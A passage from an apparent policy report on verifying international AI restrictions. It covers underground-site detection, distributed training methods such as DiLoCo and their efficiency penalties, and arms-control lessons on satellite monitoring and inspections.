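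Converting an existing building is also fast. xAI installed Colossus in a disused appliance factory in Memphis within 122 days of starting work, according to Epoch AI, which is shorter than the 145-day reference run. xAI wasn't hiding the site, so the case isn't evidence of how well a disguise would work, but an observer might have similarly little time to find a disguised site. A government that photographed every large factory once a year could miss a conversion and then most of the run.

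### Detecting works underground

Scher and Thiergart include one category of methods for finding underground construction, "geophysical MASINT" (measurement and signature intelligence), which identifies things by physical effects such as vibration or magnetism. They note that governments already use these methods for this purpose but warn that the results may not distinguish a data center from other underground construction.

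The main techniques come from mining and from the search for smuggling tunnels:

- Seismic methods record vibrations, either from the digging itself or from a signal sent into the ground.
- Electromagnetic methods send radio waves or currents into the ground and detect the response from cables, rails and pipes.
- Magnetic methods pick up iron and steel.
- Resistivity methods pass a current through the soil and look for places where it flows unusually well or badly.
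- Gravity methods look for the slightly weaker pull above an empty space.

All of these work best close to the tunnel, as the arithmetic for gravity shows:

change in gravity = G × missing mass ÷ distance²

Here G is the gravitational constant, 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹. For the 670,000-tonne cavity described above, a sensor 300 meters away would measure a drop in gravity of about one part in 20 million. A good instrument on the ground can detect that, although natural differences in the rock can easily be as large. From an orbit 500 kilometers up, the change is nearly three million times smaller, far below what any satellite can measure.

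Seismic instruments can detect blasting from many kilometers away, but mines also blast, and a data center no longer produces this signal once digging is finished. *How to Catch a GPU* does not estimate the smallest site that geophysical methods could find, because concealment can suppress the signals they depend on. For a rival state without access to the site, these methods are most useful for checking a place that already looks suspicious in images, and someone still has to get a sensor near it.

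### What images showed at Kumchang-ri

The best-known test of inferring a tunnel's purpose from outside took place in North Korea. In the late 1990s, US officials suspected that an underground complex at Kumchang-ri (also spelled Kumchang-ni or Geumchang-ri) was meant for nuclear work, which would have violated the 1994 Agreed Framework that froze North Korea's plutonium program. According to Wikipedia, US satellites had found the site in 1989, and the images showed crews laying pipelines and digging tunnels.

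Kenneth Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, doubted the nuclear explanation. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, he pointed out that North Korea puts many kinds of facilities underground, so he wanted an inspection before anybody drew conclusions. This is the base-rate problem again, since a large new tunnel is weak evidence of a reactor in a country that has so many tunnels.

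The two governments held talks about the site in December 1998. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, North Korea said the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans in, but received 600,000 tons of food aid instead. The Arms Control Association reports that Washington also offered a potato-growing project and insisted that the food was purely humanitarian.

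Fourteen Americans visited the North Korean site from 20 to 22 May 1999, according to the official account in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). State Department spokesman James Rubin said they found a "large, empty tunnel complex" (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea*, 1999). The final report said that the excavation was almost complete and that nearly all the tunnels were still bare rock, according to FAS. A second team returned a year later and found nothing changed, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

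The images showed that North Korea was digging a large complex, but not why. Inspectors found no reactor there. North Korea probably hadn't cleared out the equipment during the months of talks, because a finished nuclear plant would have left more than bare rock.

Even the inspection didn't fully settle what the tunnels were for. Rubin said construction hadn't reached the stage at which anybody would expect to see the relevant equipment. The visit was therefore strong evidence about what was there in May 1999 but weaker evidence about North Korea's plans. According to NTI, critics similarly argued that the country could still convert the site later. An empty cavern meant for a data center would pose the same problem, and installing servers takes much less time than building a reactor.

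Images are more useful when analysts already have good evidence of a tunnel's purpose. In 2021, researchers at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation studied a centrifuge hall that Iran was building deep inside a mountain, just south of its known enrichment plant at Natanz. Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran's Nascent Centrifuge Factory* (2021) reports that the hall wasn't visible to satellites, but the researchers used its surroundings to estimate that it was 18 to 24 months from completion. A similar estimate for a new underground data center could give a rival many months of warning, but the rival would need some evidence of the site's purpose, such as a tunnel, a new 200-megawatt power line and a large warm-water outlet appearing at the same place.

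Without that, the rival would have to ask for access, as the United States did in North Korea. At least 140 days passed between the talks of December 1998 and the inspectors' arrival. A reference run started on the day of those talks would have been finished by then, or within days of finishing.

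## Training spread over many small sites

A developer who divides the reference run among a hundred ordinary buildings does not need to dig a cavern or hide a large warm-water outlet, because each building needs power and cooling for only 1,000 H100-equivalents. But training is more difficult because the buildings have to train one model together over long-distance links.

### Why the chips usually sit together

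The simplest way to divide training among groups of chips is data parallelism. Each group holds a full copy of the model and uses its own part of a batch of data to calculate a gradient, a list with one number for each parameter showing which way to adjust it. At the end of each iteration, the groups exchange and average their gradients, which keeps all the copies identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips update each other several times a second.

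A gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so each exchange involves a very large amount of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long these exchanges would take for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters that took about 235,000 updates to train. Over a typical home connection, which uploads 60 megabits per second, one exchange would take about eight days and the whole training run about 5,000 years. Data centers avoid these delays with very fast local networks. One of Nvidia's 72-chip racks has 72 external network ports, each running at 400 gigabits per second.

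Developers can train across several sites by either building much faster links between them or exchanging data much less often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, similarly distinguishes large cloud companies that train across several dispersed clusters from communities that train over the internet. The two approaches look very different in satellite images.

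### A few large campuses stay visible

Faster links are feasible for companies that can afford large sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber-optic cable would connect the sites.

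The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and processes a batch in about five seconds. Epoch AI limits each exchange to a quarter of a second, so that the distance adds at most five days to a 100-day run. A signal takes only 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring, but each link has to carry 6 petabits per second, about 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. Epoch estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

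Companies have already split training between locations on a smaller scale. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

Spreading a run this way does little to hide it. The smallest of the 23 sites has three times the 100 megawatts of power at the top of FAS's threshold for a hyperscale data center, and could host the reference run alone. Each site would have a substation and a large cooling plant. Satellites could miss the connection between the sites, because the cables run underground along highways. An observer would have to add up the capacity of all the sites and assume they might be training one model.

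### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Exchanging data less often makes much smaller sites usable. The best-known method of low-communication training is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced at Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps without contacting the others. Chips inside a site still exchange gradients at every step.
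3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which gives the total change it made.
4. The sites send each other these changes and average them.
5. An "outer" update moves the shared model by the average change, together with some of the movement from earlier rounds, called momentum.
6. Every site receives the updated model and begins the next round.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to

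average change = sum over M sites of (old shared parameters − site's parameters) ÷ M

new shared parameters = old shared parameters − outer learning rate × (average change + momentum)

Momentum matters in practice. When Douillard and colleagues simply averaged the sites' models, the results were poor.

The method cuts traffic by a factor of H, because the sites exchange numbers every H steps instead of every step. If the sites in the DeepSeek-V3 example exchanged data every 500 steps, the 5,000 years of communication would shrink to about ten. Sending each number with 4 bits instead of 32 would reduce that to a little over a year. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the communication would take about a month, and the chips could keep computing during most of that time.

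Between exchanges, the sites' copies of the model drift apart, and averaging them gives a worse model than ordinary training would have produced. Experiments since 2023 have mostly been attempts to measure how much worse it is.

### What the controlled experiments found

In 2023, Douillard and colleagues experimented with models of 60 to 400 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on eight workers (groups of chips standing in for sites) that exchanged updates every 500 steps. It reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training on the same data and compute. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. Going from 8 to 64 workers, each doing as much work as before, took eight times the compute but improved perplexity only to 14.96, although a model this small may have had little left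 to gain from more data.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of DiLoCo in which sites exchange one part of the model at a time, keep training while the data travels, and send 4-bit numbers. In a test with two replicas (separately trained copies) of a billion-parameter model, this method reduced the data exchanged from 441 terabytes to 1.1 with almost the same loss, a standard measure of prediction error. In simulations, a 100-billion-parameter model needed links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second to keep its chips computing 95% of the time, while ordinary training needed about 300.

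Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured the drift most carefully, in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of many sizes with one to eight replicas that synchronized every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher the loss was than with ordinary training.

| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
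| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of replicas and shrinks as the model gets bigger, though with four replicas it seems to have stopped shrinking at the largest sizes. Even these small percentages matter because loss falls very slowly as developers add compute. Under the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results, offsetting a 1.1% higher loss takes about 25% more compute.

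The newest results are better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets each site work at its own pace while a central program merges updates from whichever sites are ready. Models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters trained this way with eight sites scored about as well as models trained in the ordinary way. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a summary for Google DeepMind, gives average benchmark scores of 64.1% and 64.4%. In simulations with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

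Douillard reports that Google also used this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization.

Two features of the new method would help an owner hide a training run. Training continues when a site drops out, so the owner could switch off a room before an inspection and reconnect it afterwards. Chips of different generations can also work on the same model, so the owner could use whatever chips were available. But the experiments used thousands of chips, and the researchers only simulated the hardware failures of a million-chip cluster. Some other new methods are at an earlier stage. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, which replaces exact averaging with approximate mixing, reports tests on models of up to about a billion parameters.

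### Training over the ordinary internet

Several small companies have trained models on computers owned by different people in different places. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 this way in 2024, on up to 14 nodes with a total of 112 H100s. According to Epoch AI, the nodes trained separately for about 38 minutes and then exchanged data for seven, so they spent about 84% of their time computing. Sending 10 billion 8-bit numbers in seven minutes would require links of at least about 200 megabits per second.

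*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run so far. Anyone with a server of eight Nvidia B200 chips could join, and a blockchain system rewarded contributions that improved the model. According to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), at most 20 participants trained at a time, exchanging updates every 30 training steps.

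Lidin and colleagues heavily compressed the updates that participants exchanged. From every block of 4,096 numbers, a participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, and carried the rest over to later rounds. For 72 billion parameters, each upload is about 2 gigabytes, which takes under five minutes even at 60 megabits per second. Each participant also had to download everyone else's updates, up to about 37 gigabytes a round, which would take about five minutes over a gigabit connection.

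The table compares models trained over the internet with models trained in single clusters, using scores from Lidin and colleagues. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores about 25%. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible ending to a passage.

| Model | Where it trained | Parameters | Training data | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 32.7 | 70.3 |
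| Psyche Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | One cluster | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 41.7 | 76.2 |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B is a large improvement on earlier internet-trained models, and it roughly matches centrally trained models of the same size, such as LLaMA-2. But Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training recipes make the comparison imperfect. The result is good evidence that training over the internet can work at this size, but weak evidence about how much efficiency is lost.

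The run also used only about a thousandth as many operations as the reference run, roughly 4.8 × 10²³ by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because the chips that produce attempts don't have to exchange data with each other. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to produce attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model, according to Epoch AI. Those nodes did about four times as much computing as the ones that adjusted the parameters. The company trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster.

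### How far volunteers could go

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the computation used in decentralized training over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts this will happen, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips.

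The largest active network Epoch found reached about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and would need nearly 18 years to finish the reference run. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins and the largest of its kind, would need six and a half years at its peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸. Epoch's most generous comparison is with Bitcoin, whose miners own about $30 billion of equipment. The same money could buy a gigawatt AI site, enough for a run six times as large as the reference run. From these comparisons, Epoch concludes that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. It thinks training at frontier scale over the internet is technically feasible, but that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather the necessary computing power this decade.

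This forecast gives a treaty verifier little reassurance, because a government can buy chips or take them from its own data centers. It could put identical hardware in every room, rent good connections and trust its own staff. Epoch AI also expects leading companies to avoid internet training because they can afford more efficient data centers, but a state hiding a run might accept the inefficiency. Epoch's estimate of the efficiency penalty is the more important part of its analysis for such a state.

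### The reference run in a hundred rooms

If the reference run's 100,000 H100-equivalents were divided equally among 100 sites, each site would draw 1.2 to 2.1 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.6 to 2.7 megawatts with cooling. That is a small fraction of the 50 to 100 megawatts at which FAS classes a site as hyperscale, and even hyperscale sites can be hard to identify. With one eight-chip server per rack, each site's computers would take up about 310 square meters, slightly more than a tennis court.

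Each site could also manage with the kind of internet connection that a large office already has. In simulations by Charles and colleagues, ordinary training of a 671-billion-parameter model needed 324 gigabits per second to keep its chips computing half the time, but exchanging data every 100 steps reduced this to 4.3. That is less than the 10 gigabits per second that Epoch describes as an enterprise internet connection.

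Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. It then extends this to 10,000 sites, where the run would need about six times as much compute to produce an equally good model. Both figures fit the curve

penalty = M^0.195

where M is the number of sites. For 100 sites, the penalty is about 2.45. The same 100,000 H100-equivalents would then take about 355 days instead of 145.

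| Sites | H100-equivalents at each | IT power at each | Penalty | Time for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 120–210 MW | 1 | 145 days |
| 4 | 25,000 | 30–52 MW | 1.3 | 190 days |
| 10 | 10,000 | 12–21 MW | 1.6 | 230 days |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.2–2.1 MW | 2.45 | 355 days |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.12–0.21 MW | 3.8 | 560 days |

The penalty for 100 sites is an extrapolation, because the experiments behind it stopped at eight and nobody has trained a large model on 100. If the penalty at eight sites is only 1.25, as the results for the 2.4-billion-parameter model suggest, it is about 1.6 at 100 sites and the run takes 240 days. Charles and colleagues' fitted formula gives a penalty of 3 and a run of 430 days. The 2026 results suggest that with good methods there may be almost no penalty at eight sites, so the true penalty for a very large model could be lower than either estimate.

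Reinforcement learning would shorten the run. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 40% of the run's operations go into producing attempts and incur no penalty. The owner could then use 78 rooms to adjust the parameters and the other 22 to produce attempts, and finish in about 260 days.

The chips would also perform more operations. At a penalty of 2.45, the run takes 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations instead of 5 × 10²⁶, so it would exceed a cap of 10²⁷, while the same training at a single site would stay under it. But an outside observer would have to find most of the rooms to detect the violation.

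With DiLoCo, each room has to hold a complete copy of the model, which limits how small the rooms can be. In their streaming paper, Douillard and colleagues count 12 bytes per parameter for the parameters and the inner optimizer's records, or about 8 terabytes for a model with 671 billion parameters. That would fill the memory of 100 H100s, so the last row of the table is barely possible for a model of this size. The start-up Pluralis Research avoids the problem by splitting the model among its participants, but Epoch's largest example of this has only 8 billion parameters.

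### What a search would find

An automated search would have a much worse version of the base-rate problem described earlier. Suppose a country has a million commercial buildings large enough for such a room, and 100 of them contain one. A detector that finds 20 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings would flag about 10,000 in total, of which about one in 500 would contain such a room. Sharper images would help less than they do with large sites, because a few cooling units on a roof are normal for an office or a supermarket.

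The number of rooms does give the verifier more chances. If each room has a 2% chance of discovery during the run, perhaps through a talkative electrician or a curious neighbor, the chance that somebody finds at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%

But finding one room proves little. It would contain perhaps 400 modern chips, fewer than the thousands that make a large cluster in Baker and colleagues' scheme, and the owner could say the chips run a chatbot. Inspectors would have to trace the room's connections to the other rooms, or question its staff, to show that it was part of a larger training run. The owner might also need fewer rooms of its own, since it could rent some of the capacity through several cloud providers.

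### Why chip accounting gains more than imagery

Dividing 100,000 H100-equivalents among many rooms makes them harder to photograph, but a chipmaker still has to produce and sell that many to the owner. Finishing in 145 days requires more chips, because the owner has to add rooms to make up for the efficiency penalty, and each additional room raises the penalty for all the others. By Epoch's curve, the run would need about 305 rooms and 305,000 H100-equivalents, three times as many as at a single site.

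Larger runs lose more efficiency when they are split across small sites. A run ten times the size of the reference run would need a million H100-equivalents at one site to finish in 145 days. Split across rooms of 1,000, it would need about 5.3 million, nearly three times ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power inside China. Bigger rooms would reduce the loss, but rooms of 10,000 H100-equivalents are large enough to be mostly detectable, according to *How to Catch a GPU*.

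Staffing also gets harder. If interruptions occur as often as they did during Meta's Llama 3 training run, each room would have one about every two days. With the newest methods, the other rooms could keep training during repairs, but the owner would still need technicians in a hundred places and people to arrange leases, power contracts and deliveries. Two people per room would make 200 who could reveal the run, and the run's 355-day length would mean they had seven more months to do so.

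Needing more chips or more time barely changes what a satellite records, because each room looks the same whether the run uses 100 rooms or 305, and whether it lasts five months or a year. The extra chips do help a verifier who tracks chips from the factory. A missing 305,000 H100-equivalents would be about 17% of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates is inside China, while a missing 100,000 would be less than 6%.

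Catching either would require much better chip accounting than exists today. Epoch's estimates of chip sales can be off by a factor of about 1.5, far more than 17%. A verifier would need records of individual chips and regular checks that each one is where its owner says it is.

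## What makes a restriction checkable from outside

Satellites could miss a hundred small training rooms, or one customer's banned run in a rented data hall. No monitoring system catches everything, and arms controllers rarely require one to. Their standard, called effective verification, is whether the other parties would detect a violation large enough to matter, early enough to respond and offset the advantage.

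In 1988, the Senate was considering the INF Treaty, which eliminated US and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser and negotiator in the Reagan administration, had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force without the United States getting some sign of it. He credited the treaty's clear wording as well as its inspections.

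US officials had used nearly the same standard in the 1970s, which they called "adequate" verification. Reagan's officials thought it was too weak, because the United States could be harmed politically if the Soviet Union broke treaties at will, even in ways that created no military danger. They wanted "effective" verification to cover those violations too. The Congressional Research Service found little difference between the two standards in practice, particularly when officials were asking the Senate to approve a treaty.

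The CIA's *SALT II*, a paper on verifying a 1979 treaty about long-range nuclear weapons, holds that verification must be able to detect a secret Soviet attempt to deploy weapons in strategically significant numbers, but need not catch every violation.

Critics replied that the Soviet Union had got away with serious violations. *The Verification Issue*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, says that the SS-25 missile, for example, broke the 1979 treaty. The United States knew about the SS-25, but the two governments disagreed about whether it was a banned new type or an allowed update of an old one, and sharper pictures would probably not have settled that. Allan Krass, in a 1985 book for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, concluded that verification deters secret violations of military significance but does little to stop a state from stretching an ambiguous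 rule.

For AI, it is harder to say how large a violation must be to matter. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating shifts the balance of power more when the limit is zero. War on the Rocks adds that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity, while an AI race might give the winner a lasting monopoly. If one reference run could secure that monopoly, a verifier must catch every violation, but remote verification is much easier if it would take ten.

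The standard also requires enough time:

warning time = time until the violation matters − time until others detect it

A warning is timely if it gives the other parties enough time to respond. Suppose a developer starts the reference run in an existing data center, analysts take 60 days to notice and confirm it, and their government takes 60 more to agree on a response. That leaves 25 days for the response to work before the run ends. Governments may also fail to respond. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

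### Four tests

These requirements suggest four tests for a rule that states want to check from a distance:

1. The limited object is large.
2. It looks different from the objects that the rule permits.
3. It is slow to build or change.
4. The rule counts something an observer can see.

Large size and a distinctive appearance make detection more likely, and slow construction gives more warning. The fourth test concerns how the rule is drafted, which negotiators control much more than they control the other three.

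The naval treaties that the great powers signed in Washington and London between the world wars did well on all four criteria. They limited large warships by size, total tonnage and gun caliber, without inspections. Coe and Vaynman explain that shipyards built these ships in the open over several years, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. Britain's Admiralty accepted that small excesses in tonnage might go unnoticed because it expected large ones to be detected.

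The same governments failed to limit air and land forces. A factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could turn civilians into soldiers, so both kinds of force failed the tests of appearance and speed. The missiles covered by the INF Treaty failed the test of size. They were small enough to ride on mobile launchers that could move at night, so that treaty needed inspectors.

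Data centers can also be quick to build. xAI converted the Memphis factory in 122 days, although Huawei's first building at Horinger took about 20 months from land clearing to operation.

### Counting launchers instead of warheads

The agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union are the clearest example of restrictions designed to be checked by satellite. Each side was threatened by the other's warheads, but counting them would have required on-site inspection. The agreements instead limited launchers, such as missile silos, which satellites could count.

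The two governments also made satellite monitoring easier. In the 1972 agreements, they promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring systems or to conceal forces in ways that would impede monitoring. The 1979 treaty went further and required "externally observable differences" between similar weapons that fell under different limits, such as bombers that could carry nuclear-armed cruise missiles and bombers that couldn't. A treaty can therefore create some of the visible differences that a technology lacks. An AI agreement could similarly require large data centers to keep their cooling units and substations outdoors.

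The launcher rule did not limit warheads. Under the 1972 agreement, a silo counted once whether its missile carried one warhead or ten, and over the following decade both sides added thousands of warheads without breaking the limit. Later treaties counted warheads more directly but required more access for inspectors. The 1991 START treaty assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors could check up to ten missiles a year to make sure none carried more. New START, signed in 2010, counted the actual warheads on each missile, which inspectors had to confirm on site.

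An observer can estimate a site's electrical power from outside, but the amount of computing done per megawatt depends on the chips. Based on Epoch AI's projections for 2028, a megawatt of Google's chips will do about 18 times as much computing as a megawatt of Huawei's. A limit on megawatts would be fairly easy to check, but an owner could do far more computing within it by buying better chips.

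### Distinguishable and integrated technologies

Some technologies make these tests much easier to pass than others. *Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, compares 24 military technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring a verifier needs. Integration is how many uses a technology has across the armed forces and the economy. It determines how much harm inspections can do, because inspectors examining a widely used technology will also see other things.

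| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range ballistic missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections but can accept them |
| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

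Vaynman and Volpe set politics aside to isolate the effect of technology, but they don't claim that technology alone decides the outcome. Their scheme still helps with data centers, which have many uses. One campus can store a bank's records and run both a chatbot and military software.

The distinguishability of data centers depends on the rule. Vaynman and Volpe use four attributes to judge how distinguishable a technology's military uses are from its civilian ones. The table applies the same attributes to the difference between what an AI rule would ban and what it would allow.

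| Attribute | A new large data center, under a ban on building them | A large training run, under a ban that allows inference |
|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | Distinctive cooling equipment, unless the owner hides it | The same chips in the same buildings |
| Development pathway | Looks like any construction site at first, then diverges | The same construction and the same suppliers |
| Deployment pattern | A very large power supply, which some factories also have | A rhythm in the power draw that satellites can't record |
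| Speed of conversion | Months | As long as it takes to load different software |

A ban on building large data centers would put them in the same group as warships, for which states have been able to verify limits with their own intelligence. A ban only on training would put them in the dead zone. War on the Rocks places AI computing between missile silos, which are easy to observe, and biotechnology, in which the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. That is a fair average of the two kinds of rule, but they differ too much for it to be of much use to a negotiator.

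### Why states refuse the access that would reassure them

Inspectors could in principle fill the gaps that satellites leave. Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse inspectors because the access that lets them confirm compliance also exposes secrets an enemy could use, a problem they call the transparency–security trade-off.

Britain resisted inspections between the world wars partly because they would have shown how small its stocks of war material were, which would have made its guarantee to defend France less believable. During the INF talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" and then decided it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The negotiators agreed on narrower access, including a sensor at a missile plant that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

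An AI laboratory has similar worries, because an inspector who checks the size of one training run might also learn which sites do national security work.

Coe and Vaynman use a mathematical model to work out when states can do without access. In a "closed" deal, each side relies on its own means of monitoring. Leaving out a small discount for delay, such a deal can hold if

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

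Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects work that hasn't yet succeeded. G is what the cheater gains from success, k is the cost of trying, and S is the benefit of the deal, which the cheater loses once the other side finds out. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain.

Suppose G is 100, S is 10, k is 1 and a period is one month. If a month of cheating has a 2% chance of success, the deal holds as long as monitors have at least an 8% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 5%, the required chance of detection rises to 37%, and at 8% it rises to 67%. A cheater who is four times as fast raises the required detection rate about eightfold, which is why slow construction matters.

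The model assumes that everyone learns of a success immediately. That is reasonable for a battleship, but a finished AI model can go unnoticed on a server, so the real requirement for AI would be higher.

Satellites are attractive because a state gives up few additional secrets by agreeing to a rule they can check, since rival governments would photograph its data centers anyway. Coe and Vaynman give satellites much of the credit for the 1972 SALT agreements because talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964, before satellite surveillance was good enough.

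Satellite monitoring can reveal information a state wants to keep secret, whether or not the state signs a treaty. War on the Rocks warns that an analyst who combines images with records of power use, hiring and chip deliveries may be able to infer a laboratory's schedule, and that future software may extract more from stored data than anyone can today.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven.

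The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. According to War on the Rocks, neither side's number came from a technical expert, and both were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. It could ban the other tests because each side could already locate those explosions by its own means. Because the treaty covered only what both sides could check from outside, underground testing continued for nearly three more decades.

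A quota of inspections is worth more when there are fewer ambiguous sites. The nationwide search described earlier ended with 108 suspected sites, nine of which held hidden data centers. If inspectors choose sites at random and always recognize a data center, three visits have a 23% chance of finding at least one, and seven visits have a 47% chance. If better images had first cut the list to 27 sites, including all nine real ones, three visits would have had a 72% chance. Improving the images could therefore be worth more than four extra inspections.

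### The cost of an ambiguous finding

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitors sometimes miss a violation but never report one that isn't there. Real monitors raise false alarms, and a government has to decide what to do about each suspicious image. It makes sense to act if

chance it is real × cost of ignoring a real violation > chance it is false × cost of acting wrongly

In the same search, one in 221 suspects on the first list was a hidden data center. Acting on one of those suspects makes sense only if ignoring a real violation would be more than 220 times as bad as acting on a false alarm. Buying a sharper image for $1,000 easily meets that condition, but a public accusation may not, since a false one could wreck the agreement. After sharper images narrowed the list, one suspect in 12 was a hidden data center, and the required ratio fell to 11.

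Governments therefore need mild responses to try before drastic ones. The Congressional Research Service describes a sequence that starts with private questions, moves to the treaty's consultative body if it has one, then to changes in the state's own forces, and ends with withdrawal. Ifft would add inspections on demand, and he wants states to treat them as a normal way to clear up doubts rather than as an accusation.

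Iraq is the best-known case in which this process failed. Its government obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that hid its weapons programs. That office also handled Saddam's personal security, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. US officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Intelligence analysts concluded in 2002 that the programs were continuing, but Coe and Vaynman report that this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. The lack of direct evidence didn't reassure the analysts because Iraq had been so good at hiding things before. After the invasion in 2003, investigators found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programs by 1996.

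Even full access for inspectors may not remove suspicion quickly. Ifft recalls how long it took to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles, although Scuds are large and inspectors could go anywhere. A state with no secret data center would have at least as much trouble proving that with satellite images alone.

Governments can also make the opposite mistake and trust a treaty too much. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) warned that a government which wrongly believes an agreement has removed a threat is unlikely to develop other tools against that threat. Satellite images could easily encourage this mistake, because images of compliant declared data centers look the same whether or not the owner also has undeclared ones.

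## Which AI restrictions remote observation alone could support

A freeze on building very large data centers comes closer to passing the four tests than any other limit states might put on AI development. If the parties agreed not to start building any site of more than 100 megawatts, satellites could photograph construction that broke the agreement, because such a site is large and usually takes a year or more to build. The weak point is that a new data center looks much like a new factory until the cooling equipment arrives.

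A freeze that bans "starting construction" would invite arguments about fences and access roads, and FAS points out that "breaking ground", the usual phrase in company announcements, is subjective. Negotiators would do better to name something visible, such as the first steel frame. They would also need a list of the sites already under way on the day of signing. FAS describes eight stages of construction, from site clearing through foundations, steel framing and roofing to the installation of cooling equipment and final testing. Analysts could assign a stage to every known site from images taken in the week of signing.

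### What images have shown about construction

The evidence that images can track construction comes mostly from companies that announced their plans, because analysts can compare the announcements with the ground.

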